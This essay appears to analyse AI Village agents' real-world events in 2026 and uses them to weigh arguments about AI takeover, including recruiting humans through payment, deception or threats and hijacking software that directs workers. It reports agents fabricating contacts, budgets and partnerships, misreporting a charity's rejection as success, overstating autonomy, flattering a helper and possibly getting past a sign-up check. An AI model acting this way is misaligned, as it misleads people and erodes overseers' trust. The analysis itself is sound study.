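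On Thursday 12 February, Alice cleaned a park in Philadelphia, although no agent had asked her to. She sent in a written report with before-and-after photographs, which made it the project's first documented cleanup. According to the summary, the agents' online articles about litter prompted her. If so, the agents did get someone to clean a park, but they didn't choose the park, set the time or organize the work, so the cleanup is weak evidence of their ability to plan one.

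Ten minutes before her report, Gemini 3 Pro had found that the instructions for Devoe Park gave the wrong address. Volunteers who followed them would have arrived at Fort Independence Park, three miles away. The agents had copied the address into dozens of files across several projects and now had to correct them all.

The false contact list of 2025 had spread among the agents in a similar way, but this time one of them caught the error before it did any harm. This may be because the models had improved. The mistake was also easier to find, because anyone can look up an address on a map, while no search could prove conclusively that the contact list did not exist. The agents would have had far less to correct if they had written the address in one place and linked to it.

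The same day, they had six volunteers for Devoe Park and three for Dolores Park. San Francisco's parks department had told them it needed three to four weeks to coordinate a cleanup, so the agents postponed Dolores Park and concentrated on the Bronx. This was a good decision, and AI Digest's summary does not mention an operator suggesting it. By 19 February, the agents had marked the Dolores Park cleanup as cancelled in their calendar file.

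By Friday 13 February the agents had 13 sign-ups, ten of them for Devoe Park. Alice was bringing a group of four, and others confirmed on GitHub that they would come. Spam filters caught many of their confirmation emails, and the calendar file that volunteers could download again showed the wrong date. The volunteers settled the details among themselves. Alice wrote that "now we just need the robots to figure out that everyone's coming" at noon on Saturday.

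About 11 agents were running at the time, so 20 hours of work took about 220 agent-hours, or 17 per sign-up. The 2025 event took a little over eight per guest. Picking up litter is a bigger favour than listening to a story, and the agents had one week instead of five, so the higher figure does not mean they had become worse at recruiting. But recruiting each person still took many agent-hours, even with newer models and more agents.

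### What happened on Saturday

AI Digest's summary of the project ends on Friday, the day before the planned cleanup. In the headline, AI Digest wrote that the agents "successfully coordinated a real cleanup", but at that point the cleanup was only planned, with people signed up for it.

Two details suggest that the cleanup took place. Among the agents' websites from the following week, AI Digest lists a toolkit for organizing cleanups "based on real experience from AI Village's Devoe Park cleanup". It also mentions that the agents added "Devoe metrics" to the project's files on 19 February. Neither detail shows how many people came or how much litter they collected.

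The hints are weaker than they look, because an agent probably wrote the description of the toolkit, and agents in the Village had previously reported a charity's rejection as a worldwide rollout. "Real experience" could also refer to the week of preparations. Still, several people had promised to come, at least one of them had already cleaned a park without being asked, and they were in touch with each other without the agents' help. Some of them probably cleaned Devoe Park that Saturday, but the turnout is unknown. The GitHub discussion where they made their plans is the obvious place to look for a report or photographs from someone who was there.

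The week suggests that agents can find volunteers without visitors in their chat. But people from outside were just as important as before, and they did much the same work on Tumblr and GitHub that visitors had done in the chat.

### The two charity drives

The Village has repeated only one of its early goals closely enough to compare results from before and after the chat closed to visitors. In spring 2025, the agents raised $1,984 for charity with visitors in the chat. In April 2026, on the Village's first anniversary, newer agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders with no visitors in the chat. AI Digest counts 17 donors, an average gift of $30. The goal on the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), was $5,000.

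Tekofsky blames the smaller audience that came with the closed chat and a loss of novelty, because many people were using agents at work by then. The agents also made things worse. They had spent the week before the fundraiser interacting with agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which have no money. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

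The rule against unsolicited messages also applied, as the agent gemini-3-1-pro (2026) explains in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. Kozobarich agrees that the rule made outreach harder, but observes that the agents spent more effort on proving that the campaign was genuine than on reaching people who might give. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment link instead of having to trust the agents.

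They also mistakenly believed that the 2025 drive, whose total they were trying to beat, had raised $232, less than an eighth of the real figure. When donations reached $235 from six people, gemini-3-1-pro celebrated in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*. The agents kept asking for money afterwards and more than doubled that amount, so the mistake does not seem to have made them stop early.

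The comparison is not controlled. The operators aimed for a similar number of running hours, but the models, the charities, the rules on contacting people and the public's interest in agents had all changed, and each drive ran only once. Nobody can say how much of the $1,474 difference was due to closing the chat. To find out, the operators would have to run two drives at about the same time with the same models and rules and open the chat in only one, though some donors would probably still hear about both.

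## April and June 2026: newer agents organize events in Manchester and San Francisco

Gaskell, an agent outside the Village, promoted a meetup in Manchester, England, on the evening of 1 April 2026, the same month as the second charity drive. Gaskell worked for three developers. The meetup was about OpenClaw, the open-source software Gaskell ran on, which lets a language model act through whatever accounts its owner connects to it. About 50 people reportedly came, roughly twice as many as had come to Dolores Park, although Gaskell could not book a venue or pay for food.

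### The Manchester meetup

The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes the evening as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell", a stronger claim than AI Digest made for its own event. The claim is wrong if organizing includes getting a room, because a person must have agreed terms with the venue, a Motel One hotel on Cross Street. The website also lists the hotel first among the event's three sponsors, so the hotel may have provided the room free or at a discount.

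A hotel had better reasons to help than most of the venues the Village's agents had tried in 2025, because several dozen people on a Wednesday evening may buy drinks and some may book rooms later. The other sponsors also had something to gain. Upstash, which sells data services to programmers, could reach likely customers by supporting the raffle, and Equal Experts, a consultancy, had one of its own people on the programme.

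That programme relied heavily on humans. Halima Yasmin, who founded a company that makes AI tools for estate agents, was due to give the main talk. William Faithfull, who runs an engineering firm, would ask whether OpenClaw makes other AI subscription software redundant. Two consultants and an independent developer had shorter slots. The five shared an hour at most. Gaskell had the hour before that for its welcome, and ten minutes near the end for questions.

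The audience submitted questions from their phones through a website called Slido. This suited an agent because the questions arrived as text, but somebody in Manchester still had to put Gaskell's answers on a screen or read them out.

People had good reasons to come even though the agent could not pay for anything. Entry was free, anyone in the area who worked with AI could treat the evening as professional networking, and each speaker could bring colleagues and clients. The same reasons would have applied if a person had sent the invitations, although the novelty of an AI organizer probably helped.

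Gaskell was also in contact with sponsors and a Guardian reporter. Since December 2025, the Village's agents had needed the operators' permission to start such correspondence. Gaskell's work was therefore closer to ordinary event promotion than the Village agents' work, and it may have reached people who had never followed an experiment with agents.

### Planning the San Francisco showcase

On Monday 8 June 2026, Tekofsky asked four agents to organize an event that people could attend in San Francisco: Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Eleven other agents, in a separate chat room, had the goal of surprising each other. The fullest account of the week is AI Digest's *Village Echoes* page, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that carries a warning about inaccuracies.

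GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed an "AI Village Showcase & Meetup". The agents combined the two before Schiavo, who was now assigned to help them, had greeted them. She offered them two venues, The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and Vivarium, which holds about 300. They unanimously chose The Fold. She signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon the venue had been paid and the event was set for Saturday 13 June from 7 to 10 p.m.

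The 2025 agents had spent 17 sessions looking for a room without getting one. The new agents got one in less than a day, but this isn't evidence that they were better at finding rooms. Schiavo had already done the difficult part by narrowing the search to two venues that would take them, and she could sign a contract. The 2025 agents could probably have chosen between two venues as well.

The event also had a sign-up page on Partiful that afternoon. In 2025, a text-message check had stopped o3 from using the same service. AI Digest does not report who created the new page. The agents may have got past the check, or a person may have created the page for them.

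The agents did the paperwork much better than in 2025. GPT-5.5 made about 20 sets of changes to a shared online folder, covering the schedule, food, printed materials, volunteer instructions and a paragraph for the newsletter. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the address should be on 26th Street, not 29th, in time to keep the mistake off the flyers. In February, a similar mistake had spread widely before an agent caught it.

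They still wrote too much, and they didn't remove the duplication in the folder until Schiavo asked them to on Tuesday. They then immediately cut it down to one master document.

Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, joined the Village on Tuesday afternoon, and Binksmith moved it to the event team. It first tested the plans from the point of view of an invented guest, "Sam", who was shy, not technical and unwilling to ask for help. It found that guests could get stuck at one of the activity stations with nobody to help them, that a sign showed old times, and that a web page was broken. The agents fixed all three problems the same day.

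This was probably the clearest improvement over 2025, when the audience found the dead ends in the story. Fable 5 looked for such faults four days before anyone arrived. Joining late may have helped, because Fable 5 had not written the plans and had no notes listing them as finished.

On Wednesday Binksmith gave the agents, who had mostly published fixed pages until then, web hosting with databases so that their websites could store what people typed. The eleven agents in the other room put 13 small services online in under 90 minutes, including a guestbook and a set of messages that would open when the event began. For the event, Fable 5 built two apps. In Prompt Relay, guests passed a writing task from one to the next on a phone. The Artifact Wall, which Schiavo had suggested, displayed guests' poems and headlines on a projected page.

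Besides being decorative, these apps turned some of what happened in the room into text the agents could read. In 2025 the agents had depended on Schiavo for that.

### What Schiavo did

AI Digest's page describes the agents as working "almost entirely autonomously" after the opening message. That description is much more accurate for the eleven agents surprising each other than for the four organizing an event. Besides finding and renting the venue, Schiavo went to Costco for supplies and to FedEx for printing after her home printer broke. She made header images with an image generator and confirmed the bar arrangements. She also persuaded the agents to drop a rule against QR codes on printed material, which they did within an hour.

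On Friday afternoon she went to The Fold and tested the slides, Wi-Fi, microphones, projector, QR codes and both apps. This check was very important, and she hadn't had time for one in 2025.

Schiavo had ended her account of the first event with the idea of giving Claude a prepaid credit card "just to see what happens". A year later, she was still doing the shopping. AI Digest does not report the total budget or whether any agent could have paid for something directly.

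### The agent that could not come

Early on the day of the event, the operators told the team that Fable 5 would not be there. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

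The organizers lost Fable 5 on the last day, for reasons unrelated to the event or to anything the agent had done. The damage was limited because Fable 5 had finished its main jobs. Its two apps kept running, and the master document described the plan. Claude Opus 4.8 took over responsibility for bugs in the apps, and GPT-5.5 wrote a backup script.

The remaining agents sometimes duplicated each other's work. When Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for Aimee and Noah, two friends who were helping with the demonstrations and games, both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded with the same file. AI Digest mentions several such cases that day. They wasted some of the agents' time but did no harm.

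In another case, having spare agents helped. Half an hour before the doors opened, Gemini 3.5 Flash cleared 12 test entries from the Artifact Wall. Claude Opus 4.8 then noticed that two more entries were spam from strangers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was paused and could not answer, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been following from the other room, found the moderation key and removed the two entries.

### The evening at The Fold

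Schiavo wrote at 7:08 p.m. that the room was ready and asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list. Claude Opus 4.8 did so within a few minutes. Unlike the 2025 agents, these agents could speak through a text-to-speech command, and four of them were each due to give a one-line welcome.

At 7:30 she gave Claude Opus 4.8 its cue. It was condensing its notes and responded 69 seconds later, after GPT-5.5 had prompted it. That is a very long delay in front of an audience, though it would not matter in an email. The agents had also left out the command that turned text into speech, so they had to deliver their lines again after a human helper reminded them. Kimi K2.6 spoke only after Schiavo had called its name twice.

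The second demonstration had similar problems. Schiavo asked the agents whom they were excited to see, and GPT-5.5 answered before Claude Opus 4.8 could set up the order of speakers. When Kimi K2.6's turn came, it was silent again. Schiavo tried to get its attention, then suggested that the others improvise. Claude Opus 4.8 filled in with a short joke and a closing line.

The agents had rehearsed this demonstration on Thursday, while Schiavo was out on her errands. All four parts came in the right order and took less than two and a half minutes in total. But every agent in the rehearsal was awake and waiting, so it didn't test what would happen if one began condensing its notes. Kimi K2.6 later said it had missed its turn because it was condensing its notes. It proposed that agents should never do this during a live slot and should check the chat every 15 seconds, which seems sensible and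 easy to try.

A guest called Toshi told the agents that the event felt like a "generic AI creativity lab", and then held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife and GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, while Claude Opus 4.8 described a blank white rectangle.

The camera may have been partly at fault. An agent that sees a blank white rectangle may have received a bad picture, which a better model could not have fixed. But all three agents answered confidently, and their answers contradicted each other, so at least two were wrong. Any agent that compared the answers would have had reason to doubt its own.

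When pressed about the generic feel of the evening, Claude Opus 4.8 said it came from "agents over-optimizing to not embarrass ourselves". This is better read as a plausible explanation that a model produced on request than as honest self-disclosure, which is how AI Digest's summary treats it. The plans support part of the explanation, since the agents had prepared paper versions and fallbacks for most activities. But the agent's statement cannot establish whether anything like a fear of embarrassment led them to do so.

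Other parts of the evening went well. Guests posted 13 entries to the Artifact Wall, almost one for each person in the room. One was a plan for a "Blue Brine Banquet", where Dead Sea experts would meet in a dim sum restaurant. Schiavo brought out a cake that read "AI Village Feild Day", and Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out that the humans had now made a confident mistake too.

At 8:40 someone in Europe signed the online guestbook and sent greetings to Fable 5. The summary, which a model wrote, says the 15 earlier entries all came from agents, but it also attributes an anonymous entry on Thursday, "wow, a bird", to a visitor. One of these statements must be wrong. The main facts of the evening are less doubtful, because the summary quotes many of the messages, several with times.

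By 10 p.m., the agents in the other room had produced 253 web pages documenting the event, many of them about a counter that one agent had deliberately frozen at 360 minutes. DeepSeek-V3.2 posted monitoring updates about every two minutes. After receiving an automatic message to do something productive, it paused for eight minutes and then resumed the updates.

### Three events compared

More than 70 people signed up for The Fold, and 15 came, filling a tenth of the venue. The Village had 15 agents at the time.

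| | Dolores Park, June 2025 | Manchester, April 2026 | The Fold, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 sessions of two hours | Not stated on the event's website | Five days |
| Money | None | Sponsors; Gaskell could not pay for food | Paid venue and supplies, total not stated |
| Venue | Public park, after an operator's instruction | Hotel that was also a sponsor | One of two venues that Schiavo offered |
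| Host | Schiavo, who answered a tweet | Gaskell in name, with five human speakers | Schiavo, assigned to help |
| Sign-ups | 8 two days before | Not stated on the event's website | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | About 50 | 15 |
| False claims | A budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts | That Gaskell had organized everything | Three wrong answers about a coat hanger |
| Human steps | Reading, votes, internet, filming | Venue, payment, talks | Contract, shopping, printing, equipment checks, hosting |

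The row on false claims shows progress between the two Village events. In 2025 the whole team lost days of work because o3 made things up. In 2026 the known mistakes either amused the audience or came to light before they did damage. Better models probably explain some of the improvement. But the 2026 agents also had a real budget and a person to make their phone calls, so they had less reason to make up either.

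People did at least as much work in 2026 as in 2025, and Schiavo, if anything, did more. The agents had become better at planning, and their plans called for printed signs, food, a projector and several activity stations, all of which a person had to carry or set up.

They also did not use less computing time per guest than the 2025 agents. If the Village ran eight hours a day that week, as Kozobarich reports for 2026, the four agents worked a total of 160 hours from Monday to Friday, or nearly 11 per guest. That total leaves out Fable 5, the evening itself and all the work in the other room. The 2025 figure was a little over eight hours per guest.

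### Why better agents drew fewer people

The new agents were better at making things for guests to use, but they had few ways of finding guests. Sign-ups reached 37 after AI Digest sent its newsletter on Monday night, and passed 50 the next day. GPT-5.5 had drafted a paragraph for a newsletter, but the agents depended on AI Digest to reach readers. Those readers already knew about the Village, and many presumably lived far from San Francisco.

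GPT-5.5 had also ranked journalists. The December rule barred the agents from writing to any of them without approval, and AI Digest's summary does not mention anyone writing to them. Gaskell's contact with a reporter suggests that the agents may have missed a chance for publicity. The eleven agents in the other room could have helped with publicity, but that was not their goal.

A separate problem was that about four in five of the people who signed up didn't come. In 2025 the form was so hard to open that anyone who managed to fill it in was probably determined to come. Accepting an invitation on Partiful takes very little effort and is easy to forget by Saturday, so the better sign-up page may have produced a longer list of less committed people.

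A person organizing a party would have noticed this risk and written to the guests again. The agents could have done so without breaking any rule if the people who signed up had agreed to receive messages about the event. AI Digest's summary describes several days of work on apps and printed signs but no attempt to find out who was coming. That was probably the agents' most serious omission, since there was room for everyone on the list.

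The loss of novelty that Tekofsky blamed for the smaller charity total probably hurt this event too. A showcase of things made by agents had to compete with other things to do in the city on a Saturday night, and Toshi's complaint suggests that the showcase was not very distinctive.

None of these explanations is certain. The difference between 23 and 15 is only eight people, which could be one group of friends with other plans. AI Digest does not report how the 15 guests heard about the showcase or why the others stayed away, so it is unclear which problem mattered most.

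Even with more data, attendance would be a misleading measure of the agents' ability, because it can easily depend more on an organizer's contacts, the subject and the date than on how well the organizer works. The agents of 2025 drew more people than those of 2026 despite much worse planning. Gaskell, which had the support of five human speakers and a hotel, would rank far above both groups.

Events run entirely by people vary at least as much. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* describes a May 2026 meetup on using AI agents in organizations. The organizers expected at most 150 sign-ups and got 1,100. They had to book another venue at the last minute and still turned people away. They attribute the response to interest in the subject and do not claim to have been unusually good at publicity. A month later, 15 people came to the event that four agents organized in San Francisco on a closely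 related subject.

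## What these events show about software acting through people

These gatherings were small, but they are relevant to an older argument about whether software without a body can do much in the physical world.

### The objection and the usual reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the objection in *We’re told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Even if an AI sought power, he writes, "without the cooperation of humans, it would remain an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam's example of an AI that might design a faster chip in an instant, but would still need people to build the factory, power it and bring in materials from all over the world.

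The economist Noah Smith made a similar argument about language models in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023). He wrote that "all they do is talk," and that they do it only when someone tells them to.

The usual reply is that talking may be enough:

1. Software can send messages.
2. Messages can get people to act.
3. People can do what a body can do.
4. So software can bring about physical results.

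Holden Karnofsky relies on this reasoning in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AI systems could recruit human allies by paying them, making them promises, deceiving them or threatening them. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can reach it only through the internet. Few of us would feel safe just because those people were physically far away.

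Pinker's sentence already makes an exception for human cooperation, so he and Karnofsky largely agree on the logic but disagree about how easily software could get people to cooperate, and on what. Both are writing about the fate of humanity, a much larger subject than a story in a park, but the events provide some evidence about the early steps.

### What the events add

The agents in the Village often had trouble even sending messages. They relied on the operators for email accounts, failed phone checks on other services and sent many messages to made-up addresses. They could reach people, but mainly through channels that somebody had set up for them.

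There is good evidence that the agents' messages could get people to act. A tweet brought Schiavo to Dolores Park to read, and articles about litter apparently led Alice to clean a park in Philadelphia. Nobody had ordered either woman to help.

However, getting someone to act is much easier than getting a particular person to act. Anyone who saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tweet and lived nearby could have hosted the reading, so the agents needed only one person from a large group to agree. To get a room, they needed permission from whoever was in charge of it, and they never got that without Schiavo's help. Many plans more ambitious than a reading depend on particular people with keys, skills or authority.

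People can do physical tasks for agents, but they also use their own judgment. Schiavo brought her own equipment to the reading and reserved the right to veto items on the agents' shopping list, and Alice picked her own park. This independence mostly helped, because the agents' instructions had many gaps. It would be a serious obstacle to an agent pursuing a goal its helpers objected to.

So the reply holds for requests that are small, legal, pleasant and open about coming from AI. This refutes the crude version of the objection, that software without a body can have no physical effects. It does not show how often such requests succeed, and as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a single success is weak evidence about a typical attempt when the chance of success is low.

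It also leaves Naam's chip factory standing. Nobody gets closer to building one by persuading 23 people to sit on the grass.

### Why willing guests say little about harm

The guests in San Francisco knew that AI agents had organized the events, and many came partly for that reason. Many already followed the subject or knew Schiavo. Nobody paid them or tricked them into coming, and the main risk to them was wasting an evening if the fiction was mediocre.

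The operators could also step in at any time, as they did over the false promises in the agents' survey. Tekofsky notes that no human prompted the later spam or the invented charity partnerships. The events were therefore harmless partly because people supervised the agents, and we cannot infer from them how the same agents would have behaved without supervision.

Harmless and harmful requests differ most in what happens when people refuse. In June 2025 the agents had about 400 Twitter followers and eight sign-ups. The followers who ignored the invitation did no damage. If the agents had been asking for help with a crime, each of those followers would have been a potential witness, and any one of them could have called the police. Public appeals were the agents' best recruiting method, and a harmful project could hardly use them.

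Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is sceptical of AI takeover stories, imagined a related case in the comments of his newsletter, Understanding AI, in which an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers wanted to build an army of robots. It would need a permit for the factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The skilled workers it hired would figure out what they were making, and some would report it.

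This is a strong argument against any plan that needs many people who understand what they are doing. It is weaker against a plan that nobody involved sees in full. One of Lee's readers gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers follow a computer's instructions about what to pick and pack. If a hostile program took over that computer, the workers could help it without deciding to. Lee thought the example was good but could not see how to get from there to taking over the world.

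Schiavo, Alice and the guests all knew roughly what they were taking part in, so the events provide no evidence about this kind of unwitting help.

Another of Smith's reasons for optimism in 2023 was that an AI that talked people into doing harm would probably start with something less than the end of the world, which would put people on their guard. The Village's thank-you emails are a mild example, since recipients' complaints led within days to a rule against writing to strangers. But Willison could trace the email Pike received through a public log, and someone who wanted to cause harm would not publish such a log.

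None of this shows that people would refuse to do harm, either. A planner with bad intentions needs only a few unusual people, and the crowd at a reading doesn't show how many of those there are. Smith answered that such people are dangerous anyway, since sooner or later some fanatic will persuade or pay them to do harm. That is true, but it matters how hard they are to find, and software can make the search much easier by holding thousands of conversations at once.

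### Motives other than curiosity

Curiosity about AI brought people to Dolores Park, and that curiosity will probably fade as agents become ordinary. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky could fairly reply that agents can also appeal to other motives.

The obvious alternative is to pay people. Another of Lee's readers pointed out that a person can earn money through remote work and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same, and the reader expected strong economic pressure against any rule that stopped AI from spending money.

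The Village's agents were far from this in 2025. Their combined profit from the online shops would not have paid for the cheapest room o3 had found for the reading. But their lack of money was partly the operators' choice, and newer models are much more capable.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). One of its four experiments compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral. The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

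Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude raised them by about 21 pence.

The participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the appeal of helping an AI is unlikely to explain the result. They also gave up real money, though not much. Software can evidently get people to act for reasons unrelated to curiosity about software, which the events could not show.

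This is very different from recruiting people for a difficult task. The donation was at most £1, from a bonus the participants had just received, and it went to a well-known children's charity. Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision low-stakes. When they gave the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

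Most of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, while the average gift among donors was about 13 pence higher. A charity needs to raise the largest total, but an organizer looking for a host needs someone to say yes, and Claude's advantage in getting people to give anything was smaller.

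The researchers also recruited and paid the participants, so Claude never had to get anyone to open a message or stay for a second reply. The Village's agents had the most trouble at that stage. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that login and identity checks may keep AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade, and that ten or fifteen minutes of someone's attention is hard to get outside a paid study. They add that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. The Village's experience fits this, since its better agents drew a smaller crowd in 2026.

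Their other experiments, on political opinions, suggest why the length of the conversation matters. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If the advantage depends on sending a lot of information quickly, it may not carry over to a tweet or a short email, which is how the agents found Schiavo. It would have been more useful with the 70 people who had signed up for The Fold, because the agents might have been able to talk to them one at a time.

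More worryingly, participants in the same experiments were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. The experiments did not test deliberate lying, and believing a false statistic about policy is different from going somewhere because of a lie. Still, the results give little reason to think that people would reliably see through an agent that lied to recruit them.

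All of this assumes that software has to act through people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in early 2026, Smith writes that he had underestimated how well language models would write code, which lets them affect machines directly. His example is farm equipment, most of which runs on software that a hostile AI could disable without recruiting anyone. But he also expects AI to need people to act for it in the physical world for years, because robots are still fairly crude. If he is right, whom software can recruit, and for what, will stay important for a while.

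### Does kindness set a precedent?

Schiavo hopes, but is not sure, that agents will have less reason to make threats if people respond kindly to small requests from AI. Her reasoning is that people and AI agents both base their decisions partly on past examples.

Schiavo set a good example by going to the park as promised, even though the agents had stopped replying. She writes that she takes her word very seriously. The agents never delivered the guide or the phone calls they had offered her, so the evening was a rather one-sided precedent for honest cooperation.

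A more basic reason for doubt is that the precedent only helps with agents whose goals people are willing to support. An agent that wants a story read aloud can learn that asking politely works, but one that wants something people would refuse might still find threats or lies more effective. A dishonest agent could even benefit if people get used to responding generously to friendly requests from AI.

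Schiavo's reaction shows how that might happen. When she learned that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", she felt dread, but the phrase also appealed to her ego. For a moment she saw herself as humanity's most trustworthy ambassador, even though she tries hard not to attribute human qualities to AI. She calls this flattery, though probably unintended. She had already volunteered, so the phrase wasn't what persuaded her to help, but someone less self-aware might have found it harder to refuse the next request.

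People who want to set a useful example should therefore also be willing to refuse. Schiavo partly did this when she offered to buy the agents' cake but did not give them her credit card.
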